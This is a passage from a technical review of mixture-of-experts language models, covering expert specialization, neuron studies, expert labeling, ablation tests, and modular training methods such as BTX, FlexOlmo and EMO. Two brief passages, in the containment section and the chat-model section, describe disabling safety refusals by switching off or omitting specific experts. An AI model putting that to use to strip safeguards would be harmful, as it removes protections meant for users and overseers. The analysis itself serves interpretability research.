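Studies of later models disagree about whether tokens or subjects drive routing. According to Herbst and colleagues, the OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers reported experts that favor broad domains such as biology or code, while the OpenMoE and Mixtral papers found that routing responds mainly to individual tokens or syntax. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) quotes the Mixtral developers' surprise at finding no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic". It adds that Zoph and colleagues,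 who counted the tokens sent to each expert in ST-MoE, found that the degree of specialization varied dramatically.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of a single dense network, which would make them more alike, and that OpenMoE's developers hadn't trained it long enough. They also put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into computer code, and recorded its routing in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. In the first layer, both uses went mostly to the same experts. In later layers they shared fewer experts, and a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. One word and one sentence are little evidence, but the pattern makes sense because attention adds more context to a token's vector at each layer.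 Researchers could therefore conclude that tokens drive routing if they examined only early layers, or that subjects do if they examined later ones.

Whether an expert appears specialized also depends on how its tokens are labelled. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAE Interprets MoE* that researchers usually label whole documents, whereas the gate chooses experts for each token. A mathematics problem may contain a long story about a train journey, and a document label counts every word of that story as mathematics. Such labelling would hide a mathematics expert that ran only on the equations.

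### Experts that serve every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that specialization is far less common than researchers believe. They grouped the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains and ran the questions through three open models: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain, they averaged the gate weights and listed the top experts in each layer (six or eight, the number each model uses per token). They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either, and found an average of 0.87. Two lists of eight that differ by one expert have a similarity of 0.78, so most of the lists must have been nearly identical.

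In each layer, two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues call such a group a standing committee. In a late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee of four experts received 70.5 percent of the gate weight.

With an even load, four of that layer's 64 experts would receive only about 6 percent of it. The figure of 70.5 percent is therefore unlikely to describe ordinary text, and it may result from how the researchers measured it. By default, they recorded the gate's weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, often with "Answer:", just before the model names a letter. A law question and a chemistry question might use the same experts at that token even if they used different ones everywhere else. The paper also reports results on general web text, but its main figures come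 from the exam.

There is also evidence for sharing at other positions. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, words such as "which" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members in at least three domains, while technical terms were spread across many experts. This suggests that some experts specialize in grammar and the wording of questions, whatever the subject.

### Why similar tokens use the same experts

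Because a gate's scores are the product of a matrix *P* and the token's vector *h*, the scores of two tokens differ by $P(h_1 - h_2)$, and the size of this difference has a limit:

$$\|P h_1 - P h_2\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_1 - h_2\|$$

where $\|P\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Tokens with nearly the same vector must therefore get nearly the same scores, and will use the same experts unless some scores are almost tied. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version, based on the directions in which token vectors vary most, and confirm the pattern in five models.

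Tokens that differ a great deal can use the same experts, and in the five models some did. In OLMoE, a token's vector has 2,048 numbers and the gate produces 64 scores, so the vector can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any score.

How a gate groups tokens thus depends heavily on how earlier layers arrange the tokens' vectors. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that explaining what experts specialize in is at least as hard as explaining those vectors, which is an unsolved problem in dense models too.

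The vectors reflect subject matter to some extent. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 general web documents with 100 mathematical ones and found that documents with similar average vectors used similar experts. Pairs with one document from each collection had less similar vectors, which would explain why earlier studies saw differences between domains.

In a finer comparison, the researchers took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixtures. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to two different problems did. The way a solution is written evidently affects routing about as much as the problem does. But all the texts were competition mathematics, so the result isn't evidence against specialization in mathematics as a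 whole.

Experts also don't divide the space of vectors into separate regions. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) found that, in six models, the directions associated with different experts differed about as much as the directions within a single expert. The gate's choices still weren't arbitrary. When the earlier part of a token's route was held fixed, the selected expert fit the token better than the substitutes in all 39 comparisons, though only by small margins.

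### Neurons inside the experts

Routing data can't show what an expert does with its tokens, but one way to study this is to look at the expert's neurons. A network usually represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

Herbst and colleagues tested whether neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models. They used 12 models and 58 concepts, which covered parts of speech, code, ordinary text and LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. For each concept, they:

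1. collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept;
2. found the *k* neurons whose average activity differed most between the two halves;
3. trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from those neurons alone;
4. tested it on tokens that they had kept out of training.

If *k* = 1 works well, one neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept. Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while dense models with a similar number of active parameters did much worse at *k* = 1 and caught up somewhat as *k* increased. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about seven times as many active parameters. Among the mixtures, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs one sixteenth of its experts on each token, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral, which runs a quarter.

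Two features of the method favored the experts. First, the researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the gate had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. Second, they reported the best layer of each dense model but the best single expert in each mixture. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so some will score well partly by luck. The number of experts could also explain some of the difference between Mixtral, which has 256, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144. A high score shows that a concept has a clean neuron somewhere in the model, but most neurons could still be mixed.

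In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked where the neurons that matter for a domain are located. They ran six models on nine types of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, with multiple-choice questions separate from free text. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, scaled by its expert's gate weight, and kept the top 6.25 percent in each layer. In an OLMoE layer, that is 4,096 of 65,536 neurons.

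They selected neurons twice for each type of text, using different documents each time. The two selections for the same type shared 58 to 74 percent of their neurons, depending on the model. Selections for different types shared 15 to 24 percent, and random selections would have shared about 6 percent. So the models use distinctive sets of neurons for different types of text. Format mattered as well as subject, because the selections for multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same subject shared only about 35 percent.

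This could happen just because the gate sends mathematics to certain experts, whose neurons then all score highly. To check, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert supplied the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so particular neurons within an expert are also associated with particular types of text.

For each type of text, the researchers then looked for experts that held more than their share of the neurons selected for that type alone. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 16 percent of the experts in a layer (21 of 128) held 83 percent of these neurons. The gate also tended to select those experts for that type of text, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 across the six models. But 16 percent for each of nine types adds up to more than the whole layer, so the average expert held more than its share for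 about one and a half types.

This explains how both camps could be right about routing. Models rely on some experts more than others for mathematics, so researchers who compare domains will find a preference. But the same experts also contain neurons for medicine or Chinese, so there is no clean boundary between mathematics experts and the rest.

Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of OLMoE saved during training. From one version to the next, the ranking of experts by importance changed little (median correlation 0.99), while the ranking of neurons changed more (0.94). Between the first and last versions saved during pretraining, the correlation for neurons was only 0.34. What an expert does can therefore keep changing after the routing has mostly settled.

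### Naming an expert

Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence label for every expert in 8 layers of OLMoE and 3 layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, the labeling model read the 20 passages in which the expert made its largest single change to the residual stream, along with the three words whose scores the expert raised most at that point. The labels fall into a few groups:

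| Type of role | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Word parts | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Continues chemical and biological terms after endings such as "-amine" |
| Grammar | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Suggests continuations after words such as "and" and "or" |
| Subject knowledge | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Promotes legal terms in patents and court documents |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes brackets and environments in LaTeX |
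| Very narrow topics | Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Completes descriptions of Iranian provinces and districts |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, rather than in subjects or in simply detecting particular tokens. The LaTeX expert, for instance, is active mainly in one kind of document, but its task is better described as closing brackets than as mathematics.

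They supported this by grouping the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of related words and measuring how far the words each expert promotes depart from its layer's average. In OLMoE's late layers, experts looked much more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some of that increase is built into the measure, because finer clusters can only reveal more differences. Ten clusters are also so broad that even an expert that specialized in biology might look unspecialized. The result is consistent with experts specializing in narrow tasks, but it doesn't rule out specialization in medium-sized subjects.

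Zhuo and colleagues approached naming from the layer's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing. A feature's strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer's output, and that output is itself a weighted sum of what the experts return. The strength therefore divides exactly among the experts:

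$$f = b + \sum_j g_j\,(w \cdot u_j)$$

Here $u_j$ is the output of expert *j*, $g_j$ is its gate weight, *w* holds the feature's weights and *b* is a constant. If three experts contribute 6, 2 and 1 to a feature, the first accounts for two thirds of it.

They applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer. In layer 30, the largest gate weight averaged 0.23, but the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51 percent of it on average. Most features depended mainly on one or two of the eight experts that ran. Gate weights alone would have made the experts' contributions look more even than they were.

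Zhuo and colleagues then collected the features that each expert mainly produced, had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 of them, and checked how many fit a theme:

| Expert in layer 30 | Theme | Features that fit the theme | Features of other experts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

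The researchers picked these examples to discuss, and not every expert had such a clear specialty. Expert 72's features covered exercise and health as well as algorithms and data structures. GPT-5.5 labeled all 128 experts and sorted the labels into groups, placing 28 experts under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 went into groups such as punctuation and document structure, which researchers would miss if they sorted text only by subject.

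The features come from one model, and the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the layer's output perfectly and can split one concept across several features. But the features weren't chosen in advance to match subjects, so their grouping by expert is good evidence that some experts have jobs that people can recognize. These experts pass the naming test, and the second prediction is right about them.

### Predicting when an expert will run

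A good name should also forecast which tokens use the expert. Herbst and colleagues tested their labels on 10 passages in which the expert was active and 10 in which other experts from the same layer were. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted cases that are correct) with recall (the share of actual cases that the prediction finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

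Most labels scored above 0.8. Always predicting that the expert is active would score 0.67 on this test, since half of the passages are positive.

Lasy and colleagues retested this labeling method under stricter conditions on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. They used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, which is closer to how often an expert runs, and required the highlighted words to match the label in context. The scores fell to 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b. Always predicting "active" would score 0.26 on this test, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the OLMoE labels barely beat this baseline. For 19 percent of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

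The choice of examples probably explains much of the gap, because Herbst and colleagues drew their test passages from those in which an expert was most active. Suppose an expert runs on 1,000 passages and responds strongly to 50 of them, all containing Java import statements. A label based on the strongest 20 would fit the other 30 very well. In a random sample from all 1,000, it would match only 5 percent of the passages the expert runs on, and its F1 would be about 0.10 even with no false alarms.

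Lasy and colleagues did better by describing many kinds of input for each expert. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 45 features that most affected whether the gate chose the expert, then had a language model combine examples of them into one description. These descriptions scored 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.34 and 0.30 for a list of the 100 tokens most often sent to each expert. In one version of the gpt-oss-20b test, recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.47, so more than half of the predicted cases were wrong even though the description was much longer than an ordinary name.

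An expert can also be hard to name because it responds to unrelated subjects. One expert responded to C and C++ preprocessor directives as well as to spices and herbs, and another to medical conditions and electronic components. To measure this mixing, Lasy and colleagues sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning and took the 20 most predictive features for each expert. On average, these fell into about 11 groups, fewer than the roughly 17 that a random choice would have covered. An expert with a single subject no broader than a group would cover only one.

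Lasy and colleagues suggest why training might favor such combinations. If two kinds of input rarely occur together, an expert can use the same neurons for both with little risk of confusing them. Spices and preprocessor directives seldom appear on the same page, so they can share an expert more safely than two related topics could. If this argument is right, training a model to predict text accurately can favor experts that are hard to name. This is a stronger claim than the first prediction, that nothing in training favors readable roles.

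The Java expert that Zhuo and colleagues found is still compatible with these results. They counted features, so a feature that appears once in a million tokens counts as much as one that appears constantly. An expert can therefore produce mostly Java features while processing many tokens that aren't Java. For example, expert 72's features concerned algorithms and exercise, but the words on which it had the most total gate weight were common ones such as "the", "and" and "of". Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Lasy and colleagues didn't test, also runs a smaller share of its experts on each token than OLMoE or gpt-oss-20b, which may make its experts more coherent.

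Herbst and colleagues also tested predictions on new sentences written to fit the labels of 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the last "the" should activate the labeled expert, which should then raise the score of "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word's score. On sentences written for other experts, the labeled expert was inactive 80 percent of the time.

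That last figure is less impressive than it sounds because OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts, so an expert picked at random would be idle 87.5 percent of the time if the load were even. Ranking in the top eight also shows little more than that the expert ran, because experts that don't run contribute nothing. The better evidence is that the gate consistently chose the expert on matching sentences, where chance would give 12.5 percent. The labels therefore describe some inputs that activate the expert but miss many others.

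The prompt alone isn't enough to predict which experts a model will use to generate its answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave pairs of related requests to Ling-mini, an open chat model. While processing the prompts, the model used nearly the same experts for both requests in each pair. Once it began to answer, the experts it used stayed similar within some pairs and diverged sharply within others, and the prompts didn't indicate which pairs would diverge.

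They found an extreme case in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, which used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and an article about the history of Wimbledon. When they kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen using a single unrelated paragraph, the loss rose by less than 10 percent on prompts but substantially on text that included answers. They suggest that the last layers represent what the model is about to write, and that this reasoning model begins its responses similarly whatever the question. ERNIE, a non-reasoning model, didn't show a comparable effect. Logging only the experts used on prompts could therefore miss some that are very important for the answer.

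### Switching experts off

The containment test requires that removing a part removes its function and little else. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, first tested whether routing records can identify the experts that matter. They recorded four statistics for each expert in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, including how often it ran and how large its outputs were. At each of 200 positions in a text, they switched off the running expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the effects on the loss.

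None of the four statistics reliably identified the more important expert in any of the five layers tested in each model. Even the gate weight for the token in question did so only in the last layer of OLMoE. The tests were large enough to detect that effect but could have missed weaker ones.

The main reason appears to be redundancy. In six of OLMoE's layers, Engmann and colleagues switched off up to seven of the eight experts running on a token. In five of these layers, all in the first half of the model or just past it, losing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083, a 9 percent rise in perplexity. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431, or 54 percent in perplexity. Most experts in the earlier layers therefore have little effect on the next word by themselves. But the researchers switched off experts in only one layer at a time, so the experts in other layers and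 the attention sublayers could compensate. The result doesn't mean that a model could do without most of its experts in every layer at once.

It is unclear whether the standing committees are an exception. When Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the committee in one late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct exam answers fell from 39 to 3 percent, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3 to 38 percent. Blind guessing on the questions that did get an answer would have scored about 15 percent overall, so the score of 3 percent suggests that blocking the committee disrupted how the model gave its answers, not only what it knew. The researchers didn't compare the committee with other experts that run equally often, so they can't say how special its members are.

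In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ran the most direct test of containment. They used Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. For each of three languages and three skills, they picked the 16 experts whose use rose most on that kind of text. They fixed these choices before removing any experts, then blocked each group and let the gate choose from the rest. A group passed if blocking it hurt performance on its own kind of text more than blocking 16 random experts did, and hurt performance on every other kind at most a third as much as on its own.

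| Group | Rise in loss on its own text | Upper range for 16 random experts | Largest rise on another kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given |

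Only the Arabic group passed once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the measurements. Without that group's experts, the model's perplexity on Arabic rose from 8.2 to 49, so it still predicted Arabic text, but much less well. The Spanish and mathematics groups passed only when the researchers ignored the uncertainty. The result for mathematics also depended on the measure. When the researchers measured accuracy on actual problems, removing the mathematics group lowered the model's score on general reasoning by 11 percentage points, nearly as much as the 16-point drop on mathematics. These accuracy tests were small, with only 25 mathematics problems.

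Salomone and colleagues suggest that a language with its own script and vocabulary is easier to separate than a skill that shares steps with other skills. This is plausible, but Chinese also has its own script and failed the criterion. The criterion also compared languages only with other languages and skills only with other skills, so it doesn't show whether removing the Arabic group harmed mathematics.

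The researchers' choice of groups may have made containment look rarer than it is. Their description suggests that each group was one list of 16 expert numbers, which they blocked in every layer. Because the same number refers to unrelated experts in different layers, such a list would mix real specialists with unrelated experts. Groups chosen separately in each layer might have passed more often. The researchers checked their routing analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it recovered a known separation between languages and tasks, but that check didn't test the removal step.

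They also blocked up to 32 of the experts that different kinds of text shared most, and accuracy on a broad exam fell by only about 11 percentage points. This suggests that heavily shared experts in Command A+ were largely replaceable, unlike the committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The two studies chose and blocked their experts differently, so the difference in results could come from either the models or the methods.

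The neuron results suggest another difficulty for containment. If 21 experts in a layer contain most of the neurons specific to mathematics, and many of those experts also contain neurons for other kinds of text, removing whole experts will damage other abilities. Removing only the mathematics neurons would be more precise, but the boundaries between experts, which made the design attractive to inspect, would no longer mark the parts to remove.

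Incomplete containment protects a model better against some kinds of tampering than others. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned a model's safety refusals on or off. Someone who wants to disable refusals only needs those experts to be necessary for refusing, and may accept some damage to other abilities. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has a harder task, because they must leave no other experts that can supply it.

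## Training a model so that its experts can be used separately

The training of those models did not require a small group of experts to work without the rest, whereas the 1991 loss required every expert in use to produce the right output by itself. Researchers have since tried to restore this independence in transformers. Some choose subjects in advance and train one expert on each. Others let the division form during training but limit how many experts can process a single text.

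### Joining models trained on chosen subjects

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, built a mixture from the dense model Llama 2 7B in three steps:

1. Branch: make three copies of the model.
2. Train: continue training each copy separately, one on mathematics (201 billion tokens), one on code (210 billion) and one on Wikipedia (42 billion).
3. Mix: in every layer, place the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original model side by side as four experts. Average the copies' attention weights and all other weights, add a gate, and train the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

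Separate training made each copy better at its own subject and worse at others. The mathematics copy rose from 14.7 to 39.5 percent on a set of school mathematics problems but fell from 58.5 to 37.1 percent on trivia questions. The joined model, known as BTX, kept most of the gains and recovered the losses:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | World knowledge | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
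| Llama 2 7B | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| Dense model, same extra data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Separate models, outputs averaged | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 43.4 |
| Mixture started from four identical experts, same extra data | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| BTX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

The separate models with averaged outputs are the easiest to separate, because each is a complete model. They scored 4.5 points below BTX, though they did not receive the final 80 billion tokens of joint training.

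The joint training blurred the division of subjects among the experts. Without a balancing loss, the gate relied heavily on the mathematics expert and almost never chose the code expert. With a balancing loss, the code expert became the most used expert for mathematics as well as code. An expert's training subject was therefore a poor guide to when it would run, much as with the module that Hampshire and Waibel trained on the speaker MHT. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that the specialization partly survives, but they used only three subjects and four experts and didn't test what happens when an expert is missing. *MixtureKit* (2025), a paper on software for building mixtures, objects that a model merged in this way loses the flexibility and interpretability of experts that stay separate and intact.

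### Experts from data that nobody pools

The last step of BTX needs all the training data in one place. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a method for organizations that can't share their data, such as hospitals or publishers. It starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then does the following:

1. Copy the public model's feed-forward networks, so that every layer has two experts, the public one and the copy.
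2. Freeze the public expert, the attention layers and everything else from the public model.
3. Train only the copy and its vector in the gate, using 50 billion tokens of the owner's data. The gate vector starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, which a separate model produces.

The developers join the experts by putting them side by side and stacking their gate vectors into one matrix. No joint training is necessary, because each owner's expert was trained alongside the same frozen public expert. Without that public expert, the average score in a four-expert test fell from 46.7 to 38.8. Since the owners' experts are never trained against each other, the developers also subtract a little from the gate's score for each one, so that the gate chooses it only when it has a clear advantage.

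The full model had the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion per token. Over 31 tasks it averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, lower than the 51.5 of an ordinary mixture trained jointly on the same data, which used about twice the computation. With equal computation and half the data, the ordinary mixture scored 46.3.

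When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The design makes this likely because no other expert had trained on the news collection. The design also guarantees that the collection has no influence on the remaining weights, which is what a publisher who withdraws permission would want.

That guarantee covers an owner's data, but a model may still have the ability that the data teaches. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing even though Shi and colleagues had filtered news out of its training text, compared with 80.7 for the full model. A model can also learn a skill from another owner's data. In the four-expert test, a dense model trained on the mathematics collection scored 18.1 on coding problems, compared with 22.4 for one trained on the code collection and 1.0 for the public model. Removing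 FlexOlmo's code expert but keeping its mathematics expert would therefore probably leave a model that can still write code.

### Adding experts to a finished chat model

Freezing everything except the experts works less well when training teaches behavior rather than knowledge. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added experts for mathematics, code, safety and the use of software tools to a finished chat model. The tool-use expert had to learn new special tokens. It scored 20.3 on tool use when the layers that read and write tokens were frozen and 46.4 when they were unfrozen. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, also required changes to attention.

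Morrison and colleagues let the shared layers change during separate training, averaged them afterwards, and then trained only the gate. The resulting model averaged 49.1 over seven kinds of task, compared with 46.7 for a BTX model and 50.5 for a dense model retrained on everything. They could also replace one expert at a time. Swapping in a newer code expert raised the coding score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category's score by more than 2 points.

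Their model normally runs all five experts, including a frozen copy of the original model, on every token. With two experts active instead of four, the average score fell from 48.2 to 38.8, and the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 23.4. Before the merger, the mathematics expert and the frozen original had scored 55.8 in mathematics as a pair. Two experts are therefore enough for mathematics if they are the right two, but the joint gate probably doesn't select them reliably.

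The same modularity lets someone leave out an expert that the developer wanted to keep. Morrison and colleagues' model scored 74.9 on safety tests before they added the safety expert and 94.0 afterwards. Anyone with the weights could assemble the model without that expert.

### EMO: a pool of experts for each document

All these methods need a list of subjects and data sorted by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min, the researchers behind *EMO*, argue that such labels are ambiguous and hard to obtain for a whole pretraining collection, and that a fixed list makes it unclear which experts to use for a subject that isn't on it. They replaced the labels with something every collection already has, the boundaries between documents. Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so the method makes them share a limited pool of experts. In each expert layer, training works as follows:

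1. The gate computes softmax weights over the experts for every token, as usual.
2. The system averages these weights over all the tokens in the document.
3. The *d* experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
4. For each token, the system sets the weights of experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one.
5. Each token uses the *k* experts in the pool with the highest weights.

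With $p_t$ as the gate's weights for token *t*, and *T* tokens in the document, the pool is

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Take a layer with six experts, a pool of three, two active experts per token, and a document of only three tokens:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
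| Token 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The pool is A, D and B. An ordinary gate would send token 2 to C and D, with by far the largest weight on C. Because C is not in the pool, the weights for A, B and D are rescaled from 0.20, 0.05 and 0.25 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and token 2 goes to D and A. The top expert for each of tokens 1 and 3 does not change.

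C is not trained on this document, although it was the best match for one of the tokens. A, B and D must together process every token, including the commas and the word "the". An ordinary model can route punctuation to experts that serve every subject, and a small group chosen for one subject then fails without them. Restricting each document to a pool trains each group to work without such experts.

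The pool size, *d*, controls how strict the rule is. If *d* equals *k*, every token in a document uses the same experts, and if *d* covers all the experts, the rule has no effect. Wang, Bhagia and Min first fixed *d* at 32 and found that the model did well with 32 experts but worse with other numbers, scoring 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts and 33.6 with all of them. They then drew *d* at random for each document, from the number of active experts up to the full set. The score rose to 37.0 with 32 experts, to 38.1 with all of them, and from 29.6 to 33.7 with 8.

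Balancing the load over only a few documents at a time works against the pool rule, and training was unstable when Wang, Bhagia and Min did this. Global-batch balancing made training stable, because the pools of many documents can together use every expert.

### The full model

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters in total and 1 billion active. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and the model trained on 1 trillion tokens, plus 50 billion in a final phase. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained an ordinary mixture with the same architecture on the same data:

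| Test | Ordinary mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores slightly lower on four of the five, though the paper describes the two models as matched. It was also lower on the same four in shorter runs of 130 billion tokens. This makes chance a less likely explanation, and the pool rule probably lowers performance slightly.

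### Running EMO on a fraction of its experts

To test whether the experts could be used separately, Wang, Bhagia and Min divided MMLU and MMLU-Pro into subjects such as physics, law and health. For each subject they ran sample questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average gate weight, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point when they kept 25 percent of the experts, and by about 3 when they kept 12.5 percent. The ordinary mixture's score fell by about 10 and 15 points respectively.

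The table gives EMO's scores without any further training. The last column is for a model that trained as an ordinary mixture for 1 trillion tokens and followed the pool rule only in the final 50 billion.

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MMLU, pool rule added late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
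| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. EMO's 3-point drop with 16 experts is therefore larger than it looks, because it leaves about 84 percent of the full model's advantage over guessing. But a 15-point drop would leave the ordinary mixture at about 27 percent, hardly better than guessing. With 8 experts each, the ordinary mixture answered one simple word problem about sleep by repeating "2005", while EMO solved it.

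The result doesn't depend much on how one picks the experts. A single sample question, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was enough to choose a good group. A more elaborate selection method from earlier research helped the ordinary mixture when many experts remained, but performance still fell steeply when only a few did. Experts therefore seem to need training that makes them usable separately.

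However, a model may not need to follow the pool rule throughout training. The model that followed it only at the end, during about 5 percent extra training, lost 3.5 points on MMLU with 32 experts, compared with about 10 for the ordinary mixture. Someone who already has a large conventional model might therefore be able to adapt it instead of training a new one from scratch.

Wang, Bhagia and Min leave the "other" categories of MMLU and MMLU-Pro out of their averages because the questions in them don't belong to a specific domain. On these questions, EMO's groups of 8 and 32 experts did worse than small models trained from scratch. They interpret this as evidence that abilities are localized. That interpretation is reasonable, but it also means the averages apply only to work with a recognizable subject.

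Ordinary mixtures are sometimes easier to shrink than this comparison suggests. *UMoE* (2026) studied two of Alibaba's Qwen models after further training on a single domain, such as mathematics or code. Some experts contributed so little in that domain that deleting them reduced average performance only slightly. But the extra training may have made these experts easier to spare, and deleting the least useful experts is a much milder test than keeping only an eighth of all experts.

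### What the groups correspond to

Wang, Bhagia and Min also grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the experts each token used, and had an AI system label each cluster. EMO's clusters had labels such as health and wellness, news reporting, and US politics and elections, while the ordinary mixture's had labels such as prepositions and definite articles. In a health article given as an example in the announcement of *EMO*, almost all the tokens fall into EMO's health cluster, whereas in the ordinary mixture the most common cluster is for possessives and definite articles.

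Some of this follows directly from the rule that tokens from the same document use the same experts. But the rule doesn't make different health articles use the same pool, and EMO learned to do this without labels. Across 24 human-labeled domains, most pairs had a similarity in expert use above 0.6 in the ordinary mixture and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. EMO's groups are therefore easier to name by domain, but nobody has given these labels the stricter prediction test that Lasy and colleagues applied to ordinary experts.

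### ModuleFormer's earlier attempt

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had a similar aim and also did without subject labels. They replaced the usual balancing loss with one based on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of weights is spread:

$$L_{\text{MI}} = -H(m) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(m \mid x_t)$$

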